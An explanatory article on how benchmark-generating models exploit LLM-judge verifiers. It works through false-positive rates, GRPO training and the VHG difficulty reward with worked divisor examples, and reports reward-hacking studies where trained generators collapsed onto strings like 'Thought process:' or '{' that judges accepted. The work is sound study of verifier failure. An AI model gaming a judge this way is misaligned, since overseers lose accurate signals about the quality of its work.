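# How generators exploit learned verifiers in LLM-judged benchmark creation

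## What a learned verifier does when a benchmark is generated

A benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Each item in it consists of a question and its reference answer, called the key. People used to write nearly all items, but now a large language model often writes both the question and the key, and another model decides whether the item is good enough to keep. This second model is a learned verifier, a model trained or prompted to accept or reject outputs. It is usually an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model with written instructions on what to look for.

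### Why builders generate items

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near its ceiling and so close together that they are statistically indistinguishable. By its index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. A recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on the evaluation site vals.ai had reached 97.00% by September 2026, and that the site has archived the benchmark as saturated.

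Contamination is a separate problem in which test questions or their answers leak into training data, so a model can score well from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or verbatim details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

Fresh questions would help with both, but experts are expensive. To assemble those 500 problems, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates. Automated work is cheaper. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) uses language-model agents to build runnable software-engineering items at an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes each. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt seven subject sections of the MMLU exam for under $15 in total. At those prices, a builder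 can replace a benchmark whenever it stops being useful, provided the new items are sound. Bouzenia and Pradel warn that an item that runs may still not be valid.

### One item from draft to release

*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. The paper's system, VHG, starts from an easy seed question, which asks how many positive divisors 6! has. From that seed, the generator, which is the model whose output the verifier scores, wrote the question "How many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares?" The generator also has to supply the answer key. Since 10! = 2⁸ × 3⁴ × 5² × 7, and a divisor is a perfect square only if every exponent in its prime factorization is even, there are five choices for the power of 2, three for the power of 3, two for the power of 5 and one for the power of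 7, so the key should be 30.

The verifier runs next. A short fixed program discards malformed drafts, and then an LLM judge reads the question and the worked solution. The judge is instructed to check whether the question is well posed and unambiguous, whether it contains enough information to determine the answer, whether the solution is correct, and whether the final answer covers everything asked.

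If the judge accepts the item, it goes to a solver, a model whose failures are used to measure difficulty. The solver might attempt the item ten times, with a grader comparing each answer with the key. A difficulty filter then keeps only the items that chosen models fail, for example those the solver gets right at most three times in ten. The remaining items go into the released benchmark, where the key determines which models' answers count as correct.

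A valid item is well posed, answerable and correctly keyed. The divisor question with the key 30 is valid. If the generator drops the "squares" condition halfway through its solution and counts all 270 positive divisors of 10!, the key is wrong and the item is invalid, even though the question is fine. An item can also be invalid because of its question. "Which positive divisor of 10! is a perfect square?" has thirty correct answers and so no single key, and the original question with n! in place of 10! has no numerical answer unless n is specified.

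A false positive is an invalid item that the verifier accepts, such as the version keyed 270. (For a model that writes answers, it is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.) A false negative is the reverse, here a rejection of the version keyed 30. Two rates follow. Imagine 1,000 generated items, 800 of them valid and 200 invalid, and a judge that accepts 720 of the valid ones and 20 of the invalid ones:

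- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid items that the verifier accepts, 720 out of 800, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of invalid items that the verifier accepts, 20 out of 200, or 10%.

The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of bad items among those accepted, which here is 20 out of 740, or just under 3%. The FPR also depends on the mix of errors in these 200 bad items. A judge may be excellent at spotting missing information but poor at spotting a condition that the solution silently drops. If most of the bad items in a batch have a dropped condition, as in the 270 example, the judge's FPR goes up even though the judge hasn't changed.

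A false positive does more harm than a false negative. A false negative discards a good item, which the builder can easily replace. A false positive enters the benchmark labeled "valid", and the next stage of the pipeline makes the error worse. A competent solver will give the correct answer, 30, on all ten attempts, but the grader will mark every attempt wrong because the answer key is 270. The difficulty filter will then rate the item as maximally difficult.

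### Checkers, judges and the missing answer key

A programmatic checker does the same job as a learned verifier but is a fixed program, such as a symbolic algebra check or a test suite. Lai and colleagues use one for a different type of item, indefinite integrals. The generator proposes a function to integrate and its antiderivative. The algebra package SymPy then differentiates the antiderivative, and the item passes if the result matches the proposed function.

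Programs make mistakes as well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes a string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the key reads "1/2". Test suites can be too strict. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, and they found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some checkers can also be gamed because they test a stand-in for the property that matters. Still, anyone can read a checker's rules and work out what it will accept. An LLM judge comes only with instructions for what it should accept, so we have to test it to find out what it does accept. Gupta and Joshi report that answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting good answers and generative judges by accepting bad ones, with exceptions to both.

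Judges also differ in the information they receive. Much of the research on learned verifiers concerns answer generators, models that write answers to existing questions. In that setting, the judge can often compare the response with a reference answer from a trusted source. Without a reference, the judge has to work out the answer itself or follow the reasoning closely enough to find a flaw, which is much harder.

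Question writing belongs with the harder case because the judge has no trusted reference answer. In the divisor example, the generator wrote both the reference answer the judge sees and a fluent solution supporting it, and part of the judge's job is to check whether that answer is correct. An error rate measured on a judge with a trusted reference therefore cannot be assumed to apply.

Benchmark builders have tried other ways to establish that an answer key is correct. In *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025), the generator writes factual questions with access to Wikipedia articles, and for mathematics it writes Python code whose output becomes the key. This removes arithmetic errors and some invented facts, but the code may not compute what the question asks. If a question asks for only some of the divisors of 10!, a program that counts all of them will still return 270. Shashidhar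 and colleagues require each item to quote its source and use a string-matching program to confirm that the quotation is there. This catches fabricated quotations, but a genuine quotation may not support the answer. After this filtering, human annotators judged about 85% of the questions valid on average. Other systems use the majority answer from several solver attempts as the key. Lai and colleagues object that agreement between models is only indirect evidence of validity, and the objection seems strongest for hard items, where solvers are least reliable.

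### How hard the generator is pushed

The problems described so far would be ordinary quality control if generators only wrote items and verifiers only sorted them, but many pipelines do more. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects outputs for the verifier's approval, and it has roughly four levels.

The mildest use of a learned verifier is one-off filtering. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had language models write 16,669 items, then removed those that failed format checks or that later checks, including a quality judge, flagged for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong key, leaving 14,893. Invalid items get through at the verifier's FPR on each generator's natural mistakes. The generators never received the verdicts, so the next batch will contain the same mix.

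Best-of-N selection, which draws N candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest score (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026), puts more pressure on the judge without any training of the generator. A builder who draws a hundred versions of an item and keeps the one the judge scores highest is also selecting for whatever the judge overrates, including any persuasive mistakes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the failure that can result, in which, beyond some strength of selection, the true quality of the chosen outputs falls while the score used to choose them keeps rising. Both papers study models that write responses rather than benchmark items, so applying this to question generators is an inference, although the selection rule does not depend on the kind of text.

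With prompt feedback, results from earlier rounds go into the generator's next prompt. Li and colleagues keep a running list of topics with the accuracy a solver reached on each (0.9 for important events of the Second World War, 0.7 for the history of science) and ask the generator for topics that will score lower. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) feeds back the hardest items themselves. Both designs give the generator a signal about difficulty, but accuracy is measured against generated answer keys, so a topic whose keys are often wrong will show low accuracy and look like a good source of difficult questions.

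Reinforcement learning is the strongest level, because it changes the generator's weights. The generator produces items, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of item more likely. In VHG an item earns nothing if the verifier rejects it, and otherwise earns the share of solver attempts that fail. The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced and which is now common in training models to reason. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an older method called PPO trains an extra model to estimate how good an output ought to be, and GRPO does without one. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and judges each against the rest. If output i earns reward rᵢ, its group-relative advantage is

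Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

Here is how that might play out for four drafts from the divisor seed, with invented numbers and VHG's reward rule.

| Draft | Verifier | Solver attempts that match the key | Reward | Advantage |
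|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, fairly easy | accepts | 8 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.53 |
| Valid, harder | accepts | 6 of 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong key, clumsy solution | rejects | not attempted | 0 | −1.07 |
| Wrong key, persuasive solution | accepts | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | +1.60 |

Training reinforces only the false-positive draft. That draft gets the highest reward the rule allows, which raises the group mean and gives one of the valid drafts a negative advantage. Gupta and Joshi argue more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

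One such accident may not matter. If the judge's lapses were unrelated to anything in the item, the generator could learn nothing from them. The danger is a blind spot, a recognisable kind of bad output that the verifier systematically accepts. If a judge tends to miss dropped conditions, for example, a generator that happens to drop them a few times can learn to do so reliably, even without intending to.

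If a builder measures a judge's false positive rate at 10% on ordinary generated items and then rewards a generator for passing that judge, the rate may rise. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the error rates in their survey came from fixed sets of outputs, collected before any training against the verifier. They suspect that these rates understate how often a trained model produces false positives it can exploit, but note that the work they reviewed had not measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

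The verifier's verdicts alone can't show whether items are getting better or bad items are getting better disguised, because both would raise the acceptance rate. The best independent check is hidden ground truth, meaning correct answers that the experimenter withholds from both the generator and the verifier and uses only to audit them. Where none exists, the experimenter can use a held-out verifier, which checks the outputs but never rewards or selects them. This check is weaker because two language models may well share a blind spot.

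## Theory: why optimisation changes a verifier's error rate

The kind of mistakes a judge makes mostly determines whether its false-positive rate rises when a generator trains against it. Researchers have worked out nearly all of the mathematics for answer generators. Analysing question generators takes an extra step, because they are rewarded for difficulty as well as acceptance.

### Random errors slow learning down

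Take the simplest reward, 1 for an output the verifier accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Suppose also that the verifier's errors are random, so that every wrong output has the same chance of getting through, whatever it looks like, and every correct output has the same chance of failing. On average, a correct output then earns TPR and a wrong one earns FPR. GRPO's comparison within the group cancels any reward that both kinds receive, so only the difference is left to learn from:

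J = TPR − FPR.

Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the average reward for a correct output is 0.8 higher than for a wrong one, instead of 1 higher. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of this difference but not its sign.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed the signal through a whole training run. If p is the share of a model's outputs on some prompt that are bad, then over many small GRPO updates

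dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J/σ is the average gap in advantage between good and bad outputs. The factors in p come from the way a language model turns internal scores into probabilities, and they make change slow when nearly all outputs are already of one kind. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, the bad share shrinks towards nothing. At zero it drifts, and below zero it grows until bad outputs take over.

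Training with a noisy verifier therefore reaches the same result as training with a perfect one, as long as J is positive, but it takes longer. At J = 0.5, it takes roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python with an artificially noisy verifier. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Training is only guaranteed to reach the same end point if it continues indefinitely, though, and real runs stop. Gupta and Joshi report that runs at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The guarantee also assumes that the model sometimes gets the answer right, since training cannot reinforce an output that never appears.

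*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests the prediction on real test suites that accept some wrong programs. J was well above zero, and the share of false positives did not grow in any of the three families of runs. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and those programs were concentrated on particular tasks. A good average J can therefore hide tasks on which the verifier is much worse.

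### Errors that a generator can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a verifier's error random if it depends only on whether the output is correct. The verifier's error rates then stay constant by definition, however the generator changes. An error is systematic if it also depends on something in the question or the output, such as a keyword or how close a wrong number is to the right one. The generator can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes the error rates.

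A little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a judge catches most bad items but has a blind spot for dropped conditions, as in the divisor question keyed 270. It accepts ordinary bad items 5% of the time and dropped-condition items 90% of the time. If a fraction s of the bad items have a dropped condition, then

FPR = (1 − s) × 0.05 + s × 0.90.

With s at 6%, the FPR is about 10%. With s at 53%, it is 50%.

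Training changes this mix of errors because it reinforces items that earn more than the group average. Suppose the judge's TPR is 0.9 and the reward depends only on acceptance. An ordinary bad item earns 0.05 on average, so training suppresses it. A dropped-condition item earns 0.9, the same as a valid item. J is therefore zero for this type of error, although it is 0.8 overall, and training does nothing to remove it. If the judge accepted dropped-condition items slightly more often than valid ones, perhaps because their solutions are shorter and easier to follow, J would be negative for that type and training would make it more common.

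The FPR can therefore rise while the output improves. Suppose a batch of 1,000 items contains 300 bad ones, 18 of them with a dropped condition. If training removes all but 16 of the other 282 and leaves the 18 alone, only 34 bad items remain, but more than half are in the blind spot and the FPR is 50%. An auditor who looked only at the FPR would think the output had got worse, while the number of bad items alone wouldn't show that nearly all the easy-to-catch errors had gone and that the judge was now of little use against the rest.

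This two-type example is only an illustration. Rad and colleagues allow for many kinds of bad output but assume the verifier is equally likely to accept each, and Gupta and Joshi point out that no equivalent analysis yet exists for errors that depend on the response. Results in practice seem to vary a great deal. Egashira and colleagues saw training slow down, stall or collapse depending on the error they planted, and the verifier's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. How often the model already produced the feature involved in the error, and whether that feature tended to accompany correct work, predicted the outcome better.

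### The older result on reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic statement of the problem. It examines reward models, which learn from pairwise comparisons to predict which response people would prefer and return a score rather than a yes or no. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised outputs against the proxies, and then scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

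They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's outputs have moved from their starting distribution. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it erodes. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, after which the selected outputs are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the score began to fall only after more optimisation.

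Gao and colleagues' explanation of the curve also separates two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise. Picking high-scoring outputs then selects for both quality and lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality. With well-behaved noise, the true score never falls, so this kind of error doesn't explain the downturn. They attribute the downturn mainly to outputs drifting away from those the proxy learned from, where a cue such as length no longer tracks quality. The noise corresponds to random error, and the misleading cue corresponds to a blind spot.

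More training data for the reward model helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this ceiling and may lower the true score. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million not quite doubles the useful divergence and raises the maximum gain by about 40%. In their experiments, proxies learned from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

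This gives builders who train a reward model some idea of when to stop. It is less useful to builders who prompt an off-the-shelf LLM judge, because they have no obvious value for M in the formula.

### How far a pass rate can exceed the truth

Many projects report the judge's pass rate because they have nothing better. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how far it can mislead. Let A be the true accuracy, the share of outputs that are actually correct. The judge passes TPR of those and FPR of the rest:

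pass rate = A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR.

Subtracting A gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × (1 − TPR).

The first term counts wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct outputs that it rejects. The first can be at most 1 − A, and the second only reduces the gap, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − A.

Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, which seems generous because the bound is true by arithmetic. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between pass rate and true accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the accuracy, and a violation would only reveal a measurement mistake. Experiments are still needed to find how close the gap comes to this ceiling. The less accurate the model, the larger the gap can be. At 90% accuracy it can be at most 10 percentage points. At 20% accuracy it can reach 80 points, and a judge with a TPR and an FPR of 0.9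 would produce a gap of 70.

For a question generator, A is the share of its items that are valid. Builders want questions at the edge of what models can do, where generators probably make the most mistakes, so they may be choosing a low A and a high ceiling. The ceiling can also change during training, because a question generator may become better or worse at writing valid items. A builder would then have to measure A again. In Zhou's main experiments with answer generators, accuracy barely changed, so the starting value of A was a good guide throughout.

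A small gap between the pass rate and the true share of valid items also doesn't show that a judge is reliable. In the earlier example of 800 valid and 200 invalid items, the judge passes 74% of items, 6 points below the true 80%. This makes it look strict, but it still lets 20 invalid items into the benchmark.

### When invalid questions pay better

Acceptance is only half of what a question generator earns. Written as a formula, the VHG reward of Lai and colleagues for a question x with key y is

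R(x, y) = accepted(x, y) × (1 − solver accuracy on the item),

where accepted is 1 or 0. The average reward for valid and invalid items follows from this formula, given a few assumptions. Suppose that solvers never match a wrong key, that the verifier is as likely to accept a hard valid item as an easy one, and that a is the solver's average accuracy on the valid items the generator writes.

An invalid item gets through with probability FPR. No solver attempt matches its key, so it then earns the full reward of 1, and its average reward is FPR. A valid item gets through with probability TPR and then earns 1 − a, so its average reward is TPR(1 − a). Invalid items pay better whenever

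FPR > TPR(1 − a).

If the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, giving a J of 0.7, and solver accuracy is 0.8, a valid item earns the generator 0.18 on average and an invalid one earns it 0.20. If the generator were rewarded for acceptance alone and the errors were random, Rad and colleagues' result would predict steady improvement. The difficulty bonus reverses this because it removes 80% of the reward for a valid item and none of the reward for an invalid one.

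Lai and colleagues write that the verifier makes it impossible for the generator to game the reward with invalid problems, but they do not state this inequality. Their claim is true if the FPR is zero, and nearly true for their integration task, which uses a programmatic checker. For an LLM judge, which they acknowledge is noisier, whether the claim holds depends on the values in the inequality.

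The FPR at which invalid items earn more reward than valid ones also changes during training. If solvers get half the valid items right, this threshold is 0.45. At 95% solver accuracy it falls to 0.045, and few judges could guarantee an FPR below that. A generator may be most exposed at the start, before it has learned to write hard questions. For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues trained their generator from seed problems that the base model solved at least 75% of the time. If the first valid drafts were about that easy, with a = 0.75, any FPR above 0.225 would make invalid items more rewarding. As the generator learns to write harder valid questions, they earn more reward and the threshold rises. The outcome depends on whether it learns this before it finds invalid questions that the judge accepts.

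The blind spot makes that race harder to win because one type of invalid item can earn a high reward even when the average invalid item doesn't. With the earlier judge, whose overall FPR is 10%, the average invalid item earns 0.10 at a = 0.8, less than the 0.18 a valid item earns. But the judge accepts dropped-condition items 90% of the time, so they earn 0.90 on average, five times as much as a valid item. The overall FPR doesn't show this difference.

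Each of the assumptions can fail. Solvers sometimes match wrong keys, particularly if they share the generator's base model and drop the same condition. If they match a fraction m of the time, an invalid item earns FPR(1 − m). In the example above, m = 0.3 would cut its reward from 0.20 to 0.14, below the valid item's. If the assumption about hard valid items fails, the advantage shifts towards invalid items instead. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. That study concerned answers, but if judges of questions behave similarly, the hard valid items that the builder most wants will earn less than the formula suggests.

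A builder could also change the reward so that it is highest for items that solvers get right about half the time, which are the most useful for training according to Rad and colleagues' equations. An item would then get no reward if no solver matched its answer key. However, an item with a wrong key would still get a high reward if solvers gave that wrong answer about half the time, and a benchmark meant to challenge the best models needs harder items than this reward favours.

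### From accepted items to the released benchmark

Even if the generator never sees a reward, a difficulty filter can undo much of the verifier's work. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study of image benchmarks, uses an identity that applies to any filter:

bad share after = bad share before × survival rate of bad items / overall survival rate.

Out of N items, the number of bad items that survive is N times the bad share times the survival rate of bad items, and the total number that survive is N times the overall survival rate. Dividing the first number by the second gives the formula for the bad share among survivors. This share is higher than the original one whenever bad items survive more often than the average item.

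Suppose a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 screens 1,000 candidates, 700 of them valid. Suppose also that the difficulty filter then passes 10% of the accepted valid items but 90% of the accepted invalid ones, because solvers rarely match a wrong key.

| Stage | Valid | Invalid | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Accepted, with an FPR of 0.1 | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
| Kept by the difficulty filter | 63 | 27 | 30% |
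| Accepted, with an FPR of 0.5 | 630 | 150 | 19% |
| Kept by the difficulty filter | 63 | 135 | 68% |

At the lower FPR, the final benchmark has the same error rate as the unfiltered candidates. The verifier passed valid items nine times as often as invalid ones, but the difficulty filter then favoured invalid items by the same factor, which cancelled the verifier's effect. A builder who audited the items after the verifier but before the difficulty filter would find an error rate of 4.5% and might reasonably accept it.

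If training lifts the FPR to 0.5, the benchmark still contains only 63 valid questions, and more than two thirds of the released items are invalid. Yet the figures the builder can see all look better, because the acceptance rate has risen from 66% to 78% and the number of hard items from 90 to 198.

The last two rows assume that training changes only the FPR. If the generator also got worse, so that only 500 of its candidates were valid, the final invalid share would be 83%. If it improved and wrote 900 valid ones, the share would be 36%, still slightly higher than in the untrained case. The invalid share depends on both the FPR and the share of valid candidates, and a builder without hidden ground truth knows neither.

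A stricter difficulty filter raises the share of invalid items. Suppose a solver gets each valid item right 80% of the time and never matches a wrong key. Of the 660 items accepted at an FPR of 0.1, keeping only those it fails once leaves about 126 valid and 30 invalid, so 19% are invalid. Requiring two failures raises the share to 54%, and requiring three raises it to 86%. These figures treat attempts as independent, but a solver that fails a question once is likely to fail it again, so the true rise would be slower. Guo found a strong version of the effect in images, where 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on images that every classifier in one family failed.

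### Judges that answer first

One way to limit the FPR is to stop the judge from leaning on the answer in front of it. Zhou considers a judge that works out its own answer before using the proposed one and accepts only if the two match exactly. To accept the divisor question with the key 270, this judge would have to arrive at 270 itself, which means making a mistake. Every false positive therefore requires an error by the judge, and

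FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy on those questions).

The bound is usually loose because the judge has to make the same mistake, not just any mistake. A judge that wrongly gets 28 would still reject 270.

The bound is useful only if the judge's answer is independent of the proposed one. The builder can then measure the judge's error rate without showing it any proposed answers and use that rate as an upper limit on the FPR. A judge that has seen a proposed answer of 270 may be led to 270 itself, and its accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to how often that happens. Zhou tests for this influence by comparing the two rates. If the measured FPR is higher than the judge's error rate when working alone, the proposed answer must be influencing the judge. In Zhou's experiments, telling the judge to solve the problem first did not prevent this, but making it write down an answer before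 any comparison largely did.

The bound can become looser when the generator writes the questions. It depends on the judge's accuracy on questions with wrong keys, and the generator chooses those questions. If the judge is right 93% of the time on ordinary problems, the bound is 7%. If training steers the generator towards questions the judge gets right only 40% of the time, the bound rises to 60%, which still holds but gives little protection.

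The method does not cover ill-posed questions. An ambiguous question has no single right answer for the judge to miss, and a judge that happens to read it the way the generator did will match the key and accept the item. Zhou also notes that the method needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which rules out essays and most proofs.

A judge of this kind also rejects good items. It accepts a valid item only if it can solve it, so its TPR is its own accuracy on valid items, and the valid items it rejects are the ones that are too hard for it. Suppose a VHG-style reward uses the same model as judge and solver, answering independently, and each reaches the key with probability q. The item earns q(1 − q) on average, whether or not the key is right. A wrong key that the model reaches half the time earns 0.25, the most that any valid item can earn. The verifier then measures agreement rather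 than correctness, the same weakness that Lai and colleagues see in majority-vote keys. If the builder has a judge much stronger than the solver, using it would avoid most of this problem.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges guards against errors by any one of them, but Zhou's second proposition explains why a panel may accept far more invalid items than it would if the judges' mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, three judges that each accept 20% of invalid items would all accept the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

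Suppose all the judges on a panel respond to a shared signal, such as how plausible a solution looks, and that none becomes less likely to accept an item as the signal gets stronger. Suppose too that their mistakes are independent apart from this signal. The panel uses a monotone voting rule, such as majority or unanimity, under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Making an item look more plausible then cannot lower its chance of passing. If the signal is strong enough that every judge almost certainly accepts, the panel almost certainly accepts too.

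Suppose a fifth of invalid items are very plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those but only 2.5% of the rest. Each judge's FPR is still 20%. But all three accept a very plausible item 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the panel's FPR under a unanimous vote is about 14.6%, roughly 18 times what it would be if the judges' errors were independent. If training leads the generator to produce only very plausible invalid items, the panel's FPR rises to 73%.

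How much this matters depends on how many errors the judges share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes, so shared errors are a realistic concern. Panels can still be useful despite the proposition, because under a unanimous vote the panel's FPR can never exceed that of its strictest member, and it comes close to 1 only where every member is fooled.

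The assumption that all the judges follow one signal is the most likely to fail. Two models may miss different errors, and a generator might find it hard to satisfy both at once. A panel member that runs code or solves the problem independently checks the answer key instead of judging its plausibility. If it rejects nearly all wrong keys, so will a panel that requires a unanimous vote to accept, however convincing the other judges find them. A majority vote would lose that advantage, because two fooled judges could outvote the one that had checked.

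## Training experiments: the flaws that answer-writing models find

The simplest way to test a judge is to give it responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with ten strings. Some were only punctuation, such as a colon, or a blank space, and others were stock openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution". They submitted each string as the response to every question in five test sets, three in mathematics and two on general subjects. The judge saw the question, the correct reference answer and the string, and had to decide whether the string matched the reference, which it never did.

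| Judge | Accuracy on real answers | Average FPR on the ten strings | Highest FPR for one string on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The accuracy figures come from VerifyBench, a public set of model answers with human labels. They are a poor guide to the figures in the other two columns. Qwen2.5-72B grades real answers better than the 7-billion-parameter version, yet it is five times as likely to accept an empty answer, such as a single colon. An ordinary accuracy test misses this because it contains almost no answers of that kind.

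Obvious remedies had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 51% to 5% on one of the general sets, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 88% on grade-school arithmetic. Deleting the question from the judge's prompt worked better in mathematics, where the judge only has to compare two answers. That remedy can't be used for judging benchmark items, because the judge has to check the question too.

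These judges are now old, and newer ones vary in how easily they are fooled. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems but rarely accepted any other string. The other accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Collapse onto empty answers

Zhao and colleagues found these strings when one of their training runs failed. They were using Qwen2.5-72B to reward an answer generator for matching reference answers, and the generator's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept rewarding. They later trained a more resistant judge, Master-RM, on opening sentences labelled as wrong answers.

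In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tracked a similar failure as it developed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. A programmatic checker compared each response with the reference, and a small LLM judge rechecked the responses it rejected to catch correct answers in unusual formats. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the model's responses to 1,000 training problems. These grades did not affect the reward, so GPT-4o served as a held-out verifier.

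The judge that failed was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned to improve its grading. On a fixed set of responses that the checker had not matched, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its TPR (the share of correct answers that it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. When the judge was used to train an answer-writing model, its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply, GPT-4o's grades fell steeply and the run collapsed. Most of the answers that exploited the judge were either a single symbol such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish.

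Even the best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for training with the checker alone. Training with the same judge without the fine-tuning averaged 57.3. The damage may also be greater than GPT-4o's judgments indicate, since Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o itself accepts some empty answers.

Huang and colleagues then probed both versions of the judge with 13 kinds of nonsense. The original version also failed the probes, even though it had not been exploited in training. It accepted responses made only of symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version, and it accepted gibberish 21% of the time, about twice as often as the fine-tuned version. The probe results alone therefore did not predict which version would be exploited. Huang and colleagues suggested that their answer generator was not strong enough to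 exploit the original judge.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues give a more specific explanation. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a response that the model actually produces, so a flaw in the judge does nothing until the model stumbles on it. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it should bring in at each training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the model's responses that show the pattern before training, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern. Their prediction was that the model would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. A string that fools the judge every time could lose to one that fools it half the time, if the model writes the second string far more often.

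The experiments were too small to test this on natural behaviour. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, contained any of the 14 tracked kinds of exploit. At 256 responses per step, even a judge that accepted every exploit would reward one only about every 36 steps. In three control runs with the natural model, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the exploits before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of these with exploit strings. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the percentages were rotated across three versions of the model. The judge's FPR on a given string was the same for all three versions, but the model's tendency to write that string differed. This let them separate the two influences,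 which can easily be correlated in practice.

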